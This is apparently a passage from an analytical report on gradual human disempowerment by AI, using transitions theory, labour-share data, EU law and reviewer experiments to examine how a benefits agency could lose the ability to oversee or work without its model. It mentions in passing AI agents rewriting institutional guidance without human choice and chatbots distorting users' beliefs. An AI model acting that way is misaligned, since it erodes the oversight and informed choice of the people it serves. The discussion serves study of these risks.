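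By a wider measure, workers' share is even lower: pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which they were below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The 52.8% and 49.6% figures cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them does not mean that the share fell by three points in one quarter.

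Workers' total income can rise even as the labour share falls. If an economy grows from 100 to 120 while the labour share falls from 56% to 52.8%, workers' income rises from 56 to about 63. Workers would be richer but would have a smaller share of total spending power, and that share is what matters if producers decide what to make based on who has money to spend.

The effect of a falling labour share on tax revenue depends on how a government taxes profits. Suppose an economy has an income of 1,000, with 60% going to labour and taxed at 25%, and 40% going to capital and taxed at 10%. The state collects 150 from labour and 40 from capital, so labour provides 79% of its revenue. If labour's share falls to 50% of the same income, the state collects 125 from labour and 50 from capital. Total revenue falls from 190 to 175, but labour still provides 71% of it, so the government has less money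 and still depends on its workers. It would resemble an oil state only if it also taxed the profits from AI heavily.

The third link, which relies partly on the comparison with oil states, is the hardest to test. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its people to run almost everything else. This seems right, so no oil state is a close precedent for a state that needs hardly anyone.

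Recent American politics offers some evidence against the third link. Reuters reported that a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI helped decide the midterm elections of November 2026. Voters could still punish politicians while the labour share was at a record low. It is too early to know how much policy will change as a result.

The fourth link isn't inevitable either, since a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. That would protect people's living standards, but it would also make them depend on the state for money after the state had come to need them less.

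Even if all four links hold, the loop need not run out of control. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence, and this leads to a further loss of 4, then 1.6, and so on. The total approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17, and the process dies out. If each loss of 10 instead leads to a further loss of 11, the losses keep growing until something outside the loop stops them. Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality. Even a weak loop could do great damage if better AI kept causing new losses from outside the loop, so forecasters have to estimate the pace of those losses as well as the strength of the links.

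### Rules that spread across many systems

Johan Schot and Laur Kanger's deep transitions framework deals with change on a scale closer to that of the disempowerment argument. It covers long periods in which transport, energy, food and other systems all move in a similar direction. A new rule develops in a niche within one system, where it solves a local problem. It replaces the older rule in that system and then spreads to others, becoming what Schot and Kanger call a meta-rule. Several meta-rules can combine into a meta-regime, which influences which innovations succeed almost everywhere. Mass production is the main historical example. Manufacturers worked out its rules in factories, and people later organised farming and house building along similar lines.

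*Deep transitions and the evolution of the digital meta-regime* (2026) applies the framework to digital technology. It treats digitalisation as the fifth great surge of economic development, which began with the microprocessor and advances in telecommunications, and argues that this surge has matured. Digital technology now has a long-term direction that is hard to change, and concern for sustainability had only limited influence on it.

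The study leaves open whether AI belongs to this surge or begins another. Either way, digital technology has prepared many institutions for AI by giving them electronic records, standard categories and outside software suppliers. The Dutch student grants office, for example, divided its decisions into steps for a computer decades before a language model could perform them.

One possible meta-rule for AI is that software produces a draft and a person approves it. Programmers already work this way, and so do some lawyers and the caseworkers in the invented agency. If consultants, auditors and vendors came to see this as good practice, an agency could adopt it even if it had no backlog, budget crisis or other local pressure to change. An analyst who studied only that agency would struggle to explain why it had changed.

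The framework's weakness is that it explains events over many decades and mostly with hindsight. It is more useful for suggesting where a rule came from than for predicting whether a particular agency will adopt it in the next three years.

### What would make a loss of control irreversible

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo proposes a way institutions could pass a point of no return. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow, less visible risks. Sahoo expects advanced AI to make this worse by amplifying whatever attracts the most attention. Institutions would then move their experts to emergencies and lose the ability to plan, and they would delegate more to AI. The AI would continue to apply the values people gave it years earlier, even if those people's views had changed.

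The first step is plausible. The US Social Security Administration moved field-office staff to the phones when waiting times became a public problem. The rest of the argument relies heavily on a model, in which C is an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions in a given year and D is the share of decisions it delegates:

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegates everything and never practises therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and has about 6% left after 15 years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years with these numbers, 8 to 12 with more pessimistic ones, and 40 to 50 with more optimistic ones.

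Sahoo considers the finding robust because such a point appears with every set of numbers. But the equation doesn't allow capacity to rise. An institution in this model can't train or hire anyone, so if it keeps delegating, its capacity declines whatever the numbers are. The model shows how fast capacity might disappear under that assumption, but it isn't evidence that institutions couldn't rebuild it.

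The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that inflation-adjusted American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending. These percentages must be of some other total, because the government spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. At most, the figures show money moving from prevention to emergencies, and most of the period came before governments could delegate much to AI. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough to validate the theory.

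The result changes if the model allows for training. Suppose the benefits agency wants to rebuild a staff of 2,000 caseworkers, and each experienced caseworker can train two new ones a year. It would have enough within two years if it started with 600, but would need five years if it started with 20. If it had none, it could not begin without outside help. Recovery therefore stays possible for a long time, then becomes very difficult quite suddenly when the last people who know the work leave.

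Somebody also has to pay for the training and insist on it. That requires money and political influence, and losing both to the labour and tax loop is probably what would make the loss of control irreversible. Links between institutions would make recovery even harder, because once the agency's neighbours had reorganised around its model, none of them could go back alone. An agency that loses control while its neighbours keep theirs can borrow staff, copy procedures and appeal to a parliament that still works. The loss would be close to permanent if every institution that could help had changed in the same way.

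### What dampens the process

Several things currently work against the loop. AI creates some jobs and raises demand for others. IANS also reports Barr as saying that competition among AI companies has kept access to AI fairly broad, which helps smaller businesses and limits how much income a few owners can collect. Slow institutions hold back fast ones, as the tribunal might do to the benefits agency. Voters and organised workers can change the rules, and Jedlička expects them to resist more as they lose more.

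These dampers differ in how long they would last. Workers can bargain over AI only while employers need them, so the loop would weaken that damper directly. New occupations help only while people can do the new work better or more cheaply than AI. A few mergers could end competition among AI companies. The right to vote is more durable because it doesn't depend on having a job or money. Its weak point comes after the election, when a new minister needs people at the benefits agency who can carry out orders.

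## Checking whether the analysis is right

An analyst has to make several choices to place an institution on a pathway. Suppose she could draw the benefits agency's boundary in two ways, place AI at any of three levels and measure its share in four ways. She would then have 24 possible analyses, and if she expected to find people losing control, she could probably pick one that supported that conclusion. The theory does little to prevent this, because it is flexible enough to describe most outcomes after the event.

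### Criticisms of the theory

In 2005, Smith, Stirling and Berkhout objected that the multi-level perspective neglects agency, meaning people's capacity to choose and act. They called it "overly functionalistic" and thought its users treated regime transformation as a uniform process. Geels and Schot, who quote them, reply that people make every link between the three levels. They grant that this is hard to see in one-page examples that span decades, and they name four kinds of action to look for: weighing costs and benefits, arguing over what a situation means, struggling for power, and following routines that everyone takes for granted.

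The reply defends the theory, but an analyst can still fall into the habit the critics described. The sentence "budget pressure pushed the agency towards automation" has no people in it, so it can hide a director's choice of one tender over another. The analyst can test her account by rewriting each causal claim with a person or group as its subject. If she can't name who signed the contract or cancelled the training course, her evidence has a gap.

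Other critics, including Genus and Coles (2008) in *Rethinking the multi-level perspective of technological transitions*, thought it unclear how to apply terms such as "regime" in empirical research. Researchers responded by separating the tangible system from the rules of the regime. Sorrell (2017), in *Explaining Sociotechnical Transitions*, finds that they apply this distinction inconsistently. One paper, for example, places regulations in the system in one passage and in the regime in another. Sorrell would drop the distinction, because roads and pipelines seem to hold a system in place as much as rules do. Similarly, caseworkers may approve drafts because the software makes approving them quicker than changing them, whatever they believe about their duties.

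Loose concepts also make it easy to confuse a cause with an effect. Sorrell points out that it is unclear whether the growth of American suburbs was part of the landscape that favoured the car or part of the transition to it. Similarly, a shortage of caseworkers could be the reason an agency bought a model or the result of buying one. Dated staffing records and contracts would often settle the question.

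The choice of cases is another weakness. Sorrell criticises the field's reliance on single historical cases, and Geels and Schot acknowledge that their own examples all describe successful transitions. Suppose that in ten completed transitions, the innovation had always passed 5% of the market. That would be weak evidence that an innovation with 6% today will complete a transition, because others may have reached 6% and stalled. If 40 had stalled, the chance would be only one in five. The comparison of German and British electricity improves on single cases by following two countries with similar technologies. Heiberg, Truffer and Binz (2022), in *Assessing transitions through socio-technical configuration analysis*, propose a way to map and measure transitions, partly because findings from historical cases generalise poorly to other places and industries.

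Sorrell's broadest complaint is that researchers do not test the theory against rival theories. They have applied it to steamships, factories and the rise of rock 'n' roll, and when a case did not fit the standard pattern, they added to the theory, for example with the four pathways. He compares this reasoning to a doctor inferring a disease from symptoms, except that a doctor considers several possible diseases. Some of the theory's users reply that frameworks like it are "heuristic devices" for finding good questions and were never meant to be "truth machines".

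In *Causality and explanation in socio-technical transitions research* (2022), Geels argues that standard forms of explanation handle some features of transitions badly, and that researchers should explain transitions through combinations of causes and chains of events. One method he discusses is process tracing, in which a researcher follows a case step by step and looks for evidence that each event led to the next.

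An analyst can also use process tracing and consider rival explanations. If the benefits agency has lost half its experienced caseworkers, the cause might be the model, a pay cut or an office move. A pay cut would also have driven people out of offices that never used the model, and an office move would have affected only those who had to travel further. If the analyst has not looked for either pattern, her belief that AI was responsible rests mostly on the theory she started with.

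### Why the theory yields few forecasts

Many social scientists explain outcomes with variables. They might find that agencies which spend more on training make fewer errors. Geels and Schot instead offer a process theory, which explains an outcome by the order and timing of events and by how people responded to each one. The same events can therefore lead to different outcomes if they happen in a different order. For instance, a debt crisis should lead to a breakdown if it hits the benefits agency before any model can decide claims, and to substitution if it comes after a rival's model is ready.

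To forecast which of these will happen, an analyst would have to forecast both the crisis and the model. Longer sequences are even harder to forecast. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 24% chance. The theory can still support a conditional forecast, such as "if the ministry cuts the budget before the model is ready, the agency will probably stop training people".

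Wesche and Hendriks (2026), in *Understanding Sustainability Transitions*, distinguish historical transitions from "transitions in the making". We can describe a historical transition as a move from A to B, but nobody knows yet whether a current one will be completed, or how fast. In the electricity transition, nobody, including the German utilities, foresaw how fast solar power would spread after 2006. The German solar industry's sales grew from €201 million in 2000 to €7 billion in 2008, but many of its manufacturers later went bankrupt when cheaper Chinese panels arrived.

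Formal models might help, and Sorrell criticises the field for rejecting agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms reacting to one another. *Synergies (and potential conflicts) of applying system dynamics* describes work in progress on linking transitions theory to models built from stocks, flows and feedback. Neither kind of model could predict an election or a debt crisis. Their main benefit would be that the analyst has to write down her assumptions. For example, Sahoo's point of no return depended on an equation in which an institution could never rebuild lost capacity, and readers can see that assumption because he published the equation.

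Analysts who borrow terms from physics without a model can easily assume too much. The review *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* separates three properties that are often confused. A change can be abrupt, critical or irreversible without being the other two. Water freezes abruptly, but the change is reversible. Iron's magnetisation grows continuously from zero as the iron cools below a certain temperature, yet physicists call this transition critical because the material becomes extremely sensitive near that temperature.

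Warning signs are not guaranteed either, as the same review shows with the example of a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When a fibre breaks, the others carry its share. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths differ widely, damage builds up gradually and there is no single threshold. Growing waves of breakage signal that collapse is near only when the differences in strength fall between these extremes. By analogy, benefits agencies that all rent the same model and have equally few caseworkers left might fail together with little warning, though nobody has shown that agencies behave like fibres. An analyst who writes that an agency has passed a tipping point should say whether she means that the change was sudden or that it can't be undone.

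### Where the comparison with AI may fail

The historical transitions took decades, long enough for their phases to separate. In software development, AI was already writing most of the code at some companies while the design of the tools was still changing every few months. The signs of readiness may therefore appear out of order, and an analysis can go out of date before anyone acts on it. But other parts of an institution, such as its statutes and the training of its staff, still change slowly, so the theory is probably more reliable for them than for the technology.

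Unlike a steamship, an AI agent can draft the guidance that other agents follow. It could therefore change an agency's rules without negotiation between people or selection by a market, the two processes that Geels and Schot recognise. The analyst can treat AI as an ordinary technology as long as she can trace each change to someone who chose it or knowingly approved it. If she can't, the theory has probably left out something that now affects the outcome.

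Because the transitions in the historical cases replaced people with other people, the theory has no separate category for a new system that needs hardly anyone. A benefits system run entirely by software would count as a completed transition, like the move from sail to steam. An analyst could therefore identify the pathway correctly and still be wrong about what it means for human control.

### Transitions that make things worse

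Most transitions researchers study changes they would welcome. In *Unsustainabilities*, Markard, Wells and colleagues (2023) argue that the field is biased towards the positive and overlooks harmful innovations. They examine SUVs, which entrench an existing transport system, and space tourism, which might create a new one. Such innovations often don't need a subsidy or a sympathetic ministry to protect them, because wealthy companies already back them. An analyst who looks for AI only in official pilot projects could miss the uses that spread because they are profitable.

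A welcome change can also draw attention away from a harmful one. Markard and colleagues suggest that enthusiasm for electric cars has obscured the shift to SUVs, which take more material to build and more energy to run than smaller cars. In a benefits agency, a carefully reviewed chatbot might get all the attention while the finance ministry assumes that AI will let the agency manage with fewer staff.

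Markard and colleagues also stress that needs develop together with technology. Once people rely on something, it is very difficult to take away. Claimants who get used to a decision within an hour may oppose a return to caseworkers who take six weeks, even if the caseworkers are fairer. An analyst who asks only whether the agency could work without its model would miss this source of lock-in.

Markard and colleagues chose two innovations that they already considered problematic, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often new technologies turn out badly. They focus mainly on climate damage, which can grow while people remain fully in charge. They note that no innovation is sustainable or unsustainable in itself, because its effects depend on how people sell and use it.

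### Predictions that could fail

The analyst can protect herself against the 24 possible analyses by choosing one in advance and writing down its predictions. Geels and Schot list the main actors and typical moves on each pathway, and the table below translates these into observations for a public agency with an annual budget. The deadlines and the contrary evidence are untested suggestions.

| Pathway | What should appear | Within | What would count against it |
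|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Outside critics get a rule or procedure changed; the agency's own managers lead the change; the same teams still decide claims | 18 months | The same complaints recur and nothing has changed except the agency's public statements |
| Substitution | A newcomer takes a growing share of the work in most quarters; the incumbent speeds up or cuts costs in response; lawmakers or funders start to adjust the rules to the newcomer | 24 months | The newcomer grows, but the incumbent's workload and budget hold steady |
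| Reconfiguration | The agency adopts a second tool that depends on the first; work takes a new route between teams; outside suppliers compete to provide parts of the work | 18 months | The agency switches the first tool off for a week, and work returns to its old route without difficulty |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | Managers stop paying for training and improvements; at least two rival replacements get funding; officials disagree about how to judge them | 12 months | Managers win back money for the old system and defend it |

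The time limits should match the pace of the institution. A company with monthly sales figures could use shorter limits, while a court that waits years for a change in the law would need longer ones. The analyst should also settle details in advance, such as how large an increase counts as growth, because she will be tempted to adjust them later.

An observation helps show which pathway an institution is on only if it is more likely on one pathway than on another. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the agency is on the reconfiguration pathway and a 40% chance that it is on the transformation pathway. She then learns it has bought a second tool that depends on the first. If such a purchase had an 80% chance under reconfiguration and a 30% chance under transformation, the probability of reconfiguration rises to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12), or 80%. If she learns only that staff use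 AI more than last year, she should hardly change her mind, because she would expect that on either pathway.

A prediction can fail even if she chose the right pathway. The timing may be off, or a ministry may have read her analysis and rehired caseworkers. Jedlička says accounts of disempowerment leave out this kind of response. She should record what people did in response so she can tell these cases apart. But if she explains away every failure like this, her predictions can't test her analysis.

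Predictions about control need a separate test, because an analyst can identify the right pathway and still be wrong about control. The agency could spend one day a year deciding claims without the model. If the analyst believes that people are losing control, she should predict that they will decide fewer claims, or make more errors, than in the previous year's test. A better result than she predicted would be evidence against her view, as would a case in which the agency rejected a vendor's update and kept working.

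### What two studies of AI users found

The largest study of disempowerment in real use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors also co-wrote the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

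Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. One example is a user who has Claude write messages to a partner and sends them unchanged. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-point scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent and writing "it wasn't me".

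| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% |

Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the mix of users who gave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which could be a problem if developers train models on such ratings.

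The rates are rough. The AI ratings fell within one step of human ratings in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. Because severe cases are so rare, a few errors can distort the rates. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would make up 0.05% of conversations, about two thirds of the highest severe rate for distorted beliefs. However, the researchers consider their figures for actual harm a likely lower bound, because they looked at single conversations and could not see regret that came later.

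Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied far fewer people in much more depth. Between April and July 2025, they followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Participants kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews in their homes and offices, and 12 gave a second interview. Google, which makes its own chatbot, paid for the research.

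Most participants felt that AI had made them more capable. They often kept using it after serious failures. One business owner did so after a chatbot repeatedly promised an investor presentation and then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. People with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, while some with secure lives reported none. Gains in dealing with large systems and institutions were less common than other kinds, although one father learned enough about autism services to judge the clinicians treating his son. A German participant described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society.

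One might expect this combination of personal confidence and political powerlessness early in gradual disempowerment. But it would also fit if nothing had changed, since most people had little influence over the labour market before chatbots. Beacock and colleagues have no measurements from before their participants began using AI, and they warn that some of the reported gains may be illusory.

### Why data on users can't settle claims about institutions

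Individual gains can cancel out. A chatbot might help one claimant write a better appeal, and she would rightly feel more capable. If every claimant did the same and the number of appeals doubled, a tribunal with the same number of members would take about twice as long to hear them. Surveys of claimants might then show that AI had empowered them, even while the tribunal was becoming a weaker check on the agency.

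People can also lose control of an institution without being misled. Ministers and caseworkers might understand the model perfectly and agree with all its drafts, but have nobody left who could decide a claim without it. Sharma and colleagues would not necessarily count this as disempowerment. They count lost skills only when the loss affects someone's ability to see the world accurately or act on her values, and they give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the individual kind, and leave structural forms to future research.

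High rates of individual harm also would not prove that an institution had lost control, because second readers, supervisors and tribunals can catch one person's mistakes. Both studies leave out people who never use a chatbot but whose claims a model decides.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two levels might connect. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If these teams win because they are cheaper or faster, even though their work departs from human values, important work could drift away from what people want. To test this, researchers would need to compare the work of mixed teams with that of all-human teams, which they can't do with data from consumer conversations.

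For a single agency, an analyst would need these records over several years:

- how long caseworkers spend on each draft, how often they change it, and how often the tribunal overturns drafts that they approved unchanged
- how long it takes for new ministerial guidance to change decisions
- how many staff can decide a claim without the model, and how they perform when they try
- who requested and approved each change to the model and its instructions
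- the same figures, where they apply, from a similar agency that does not use the model

Parts of such a record exist for other institutions. The Swedish screening trial counted how often radiologists overruled the software, and the audit of the IRS counted the specialists who left. Neither followed both figures in one institution over several years. An agency may have much of this information in its software logs and personnel files, but it can't find out how well its staff worked without the software last year if nobody measured it at the time.

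## Choosing measures that keep people in control

A measure that protects human control on one pathway may do nothing on another. A union agreement can limit how a benefits agency uses AI in its casework, but it has no effect on an outside company that employs none of the union's members.

### Matching measures to pathways

The matches below are inferences from the historical cases. No study has tested which measures preserve human control on which pathway.

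| Pathway | Measures that fit | What speaks for them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Protected trials; keeping the skills to work without AI | Incumbents still have the money, staff and authority to change course | Incumbents may test only the uses that suit them |
| Substitution | Rules on who may decide, for newcomers as well as incumbents | A regulator can set terms while newcomers are still small | Customers may move abroad, as LIFFE's did |
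| Reconfiguration | Collective bargaining; deliberate phase-out of harmful practices | Staff notice changes in the work that nobody announced | Each change may look too small to fight over |
| De-alignment and re-alignment | A reserve of trained staff; trials of several replacements; short contracts | Nobody has time to train staff once the crisis has begun | Ministers short of money may cut the reserve first |

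Protected trials apply the idea of a niche. An agency could shelter an AI system by testing it on closed cases. It could also shelter a human way of working, for example by exempting one regional office from the daily target and letting its caseworkers decide claims without the model. Those caseworkers would keep their skills, and the agency would have something to compare the model with.

Each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, running by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026). But a sandbox can act as a niche, and niches exist to help innovations grow, so a trial can win a system supporters before anyone knows whether it is safe. A trial protects human control better if its organisers decide in advance what result would end it, and keep the staff needed to return to the old method.

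Governments use deliberate phase-out to end a technology by a set date, as they have done with incandescent light bulbs. To protect human control, a government could phase out a harmful practice, such as the income averaging in Robodebt or a target of 120 drafts a day. A set date gives everyone time to prepare but also gives opponents time to organise. German utilities lobbied for years against the nuclear phase-out and persuaded the government elected in 2009 to overturn it, though that government reinstated it after the Fukushima accident. A ministry could also misuse the method by setting a date to end manual casework before anyone has shown that the model can replace it.

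### What EU law requires

The European Union has two main rules on who may decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions, such as refusing someone benefits, that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. A national law can also authorise automated decisions if it includes safeguards, and a benefits agency would probably rely on this exception.

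An agency might argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated, and so fall outside the ban, because a caseworker spends four minutes on each draft. That argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The European Commission has proposed making it easier to use automated decision-making. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, criticised the proposal for moving away from a ban with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft discussed by the member states had dropped the change.

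Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, overrule its output and stop it.

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates for the high-risk requirements:

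| Date | What the requirements apply to |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the act, including decisions on benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Systems for public authorities that were already in use before the requirements applied |

An older system comes under the act sooner if its design changes significantly. Otherwise, an agency that introduces a model in November 2027 could use it for almost three years before having to meet Article 14.

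*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms of human oversight. People in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and people over the loop set its objectives and review its overall performance. Article 14 doesn't prescribe any one of these, and all of them depend on people noticing when the system is wrong.

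### How often reviewers catch machine errors

Reviewers can correct errors only in the cases they see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (November 2026) uses a simulation to compare two ways of finding mistakes in American food benefits. People either review only the cases that AI flags or also carry out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. The simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they see.

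| Share of detectable errors that AI flags | Jurisdictions reaching the target, flagged cases only | Jurisdictions reaching the target, both kinds of review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Adding ordinary review to weak AI helped more than perfecting the AI, because the AI cannot detect some kinds of error however well it works. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory experiment on AI in public services, likewise concludes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test the reviewers.

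Even a caseworker who sees the case may miss the error. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen with Avola, a Dutch tool that supports decisions on benefits. Avola's entry in a public register stresses that a caseworker has the final say. But in the paper's hypothetical scenario, a database check fails, the caseworker trusts the result, and an eligible person loses their benefits.

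Two July 2026 studies of reviewers' performance reached different results. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely revised their own ratings afterwards, which matters because a caseworker who notices a doubtful draft helps the claimant only if she then changes it.

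*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, often over a debt. Reviewers checked whether the paperwork met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They also made 48% fewer errors about the debtor's address. The task probably suits AI assistance because a reviewer can follow a citation and see whether the address is there.

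Reviewers may also treat errors differently depending on who is harmed. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one exercise each. Every teacher saw a score of 5 out of 10, attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI. The correct score was either 8 or 2, which the teachers could work out because the researchers had marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

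When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the fair grade than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers. If caseworkers behave the same way, they will be slowest to correct the model when it refuses people who are entitled to help. An agency could test this by comparing how often caseworkers correct wrong refusals and wrong awards.

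Simple remedies have mixed results. In an experiment from April 2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said they noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not, though noticing some errors is easier than catching most of them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on how people check the work of AI agents. A new interface that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If an agency surveyed its caseworkers about such an interface, they would therefore report that oversight had improved, even if they were no more accurate.

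The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), shows which errors people miss. The researchers chose the emissions figures and the errors in them, presented the figures as copied from company reports by an AI, and had 2,784 people check them.

| Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | about 77% |
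| Figure that broke the rules given in the instructions | 31% |

The last figure is the most worrying for a benefits agency because disability claims often depend on rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. Participants corrected the AI less often when they had to supply the right value themselves, which suggests an agency should make changing a draft as easy as approving it. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better because they let fewer errors through, though they also rejected more correct values.

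Prejudice can also affect reviewers. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes people who overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Measuring only how often officials agree with a model would not reveal this bias.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks. A caseworker who has handled claims for ten years may notice things that a participant paid about £2 would miss, but pressure from a backlog and a manager may also make her check less carefully.

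In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that people rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others, and that when the AI performs better than they do, their involvement tends to make the results less accurate. An agency might therefore get more decisions right by removing its reviewers. But accuracy is only one reason to keep them. The agency also needs people who will notice when the rules have changed and the model's decisions have not, and who can stop using the model altogether.

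### Why checking is not enough

Suppose a benefits agency, smaller than the one in the earlier examples, makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Each takes half an hour by hand, and each employee works 1,600 hours a year.

| Task | Hours a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Check 5% of decisions thoroughly | 25,000 | about 16 |
| Spend four minutes approving every draft | about 66,700 | about 42 |
| Make every decision without AI | 500,000 | about 313 |

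With 16 checkers, the agency could truthfully report that experts had reviewed 50,000 decisions. But if it had to withdraw the model, they could decide only about 51,000 claims in a year, leaving nearly 950,000 claimants waiting. If each experienced caseworker could train two new ones a year, as in the earlier example, the agency would need three years to go from 16 caseworkers to 313, and the trainers would have less time to decide claims.

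The checks may also be weaker than they look. Suppose the model gets 2% of decisions wrong, so the sample of 50,000 contains 1,000 errors. If the checkers performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would catch 440 of these errors and object to 4,900 correct decisions. Only about 8% of their objections would be right. Someone would then have to work out the correct answer in each disputed case, which requires skill in deciding claims.

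Deciding a claim is also different work from checking a draft. A checker looks for faults in a finished argument, but a caseworker without a draft has to notice what evidence is missing, ring the doctor and form her own view. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such skills can fade with routine use of AI, though its evidence is weak.

An agency could also lose these skills early if people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". A falling training budget may therefore be an earlier warning sign than a rise in the number of drafts the model writes.

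An agency could keep 313 trained people and have each spend a tenth of their time deciding claims without the model. This practice would take as many hours as 31 full-time jobs and produce 100,000 decisions a year to compare with the model's, which is better evidence than a checker's opinion of a draft. The staff could spend the rest of their time on appeals, visits to claimants and checks on the model.

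The arrangement is expensive because the agency still has to pay all 313 people. A cheaper version would keep 31 full-time caseworkers, enough to decide the most urgent tenth of claims in an emergency. Ministers would have to decide how many claimants could safely wait, and it seems better to do that before a breakdown than during one.

### Resistance that protects the public, or only incumbents

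The people most likely to defend a reserve of 313 caseworkers are the caseworkers. Geels gave such incumbent resistance a larger place in transitions theory in 2014, using British electricity as his case. He concluded that resistance from the coal, gas and nuclear industries was cancelling out the benefits of more renewable power, and that policymakers and many researchers expected too much from innovation alone. He distinguishes four forms of power, illustrated here with a benefits agency:

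- *Instrumental:* a caseworkers' union uses its money and contacts to take the ministry to court.
- *Discursive:* officials persuade the public that deciding on disability requires human judgement.
- *Material:* the agency invests in the old process so that it becomes faster and cheaper.
- *Institutional:* the statute requires a named officer to decide each claim, which favours those already in the job.

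Incumbents can also accept some changes in order to resist others. Ford and Newell (2021) argue that such combinations of resistance and accommodation help keep a regime stable. An agency might welcome a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours while refusing to use a model in its decisions.

Resistance by caseworkers, like other forms of lock-in, can be a safeguard because it preserves their skills and their ability to refuse. But it can also protect an agency that treats claimants badly. Claimants who wait six months for a decision have little reason to defend the process, and a model might treat some of them more fairly.

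Resisters' demands can help an analyst judge whose interests they are defending. Caseworkers who want more time per claim, and who offer to publish their own error rates, are probably defending something that claimants need. A demand for a fixed number of posts is harder to interpret because it protects jobs but may also preserve the ability to work without AI. The analyst should also ask claimants what they need, because an agency and its union can easily agree on terms that suit them both but not claimants.

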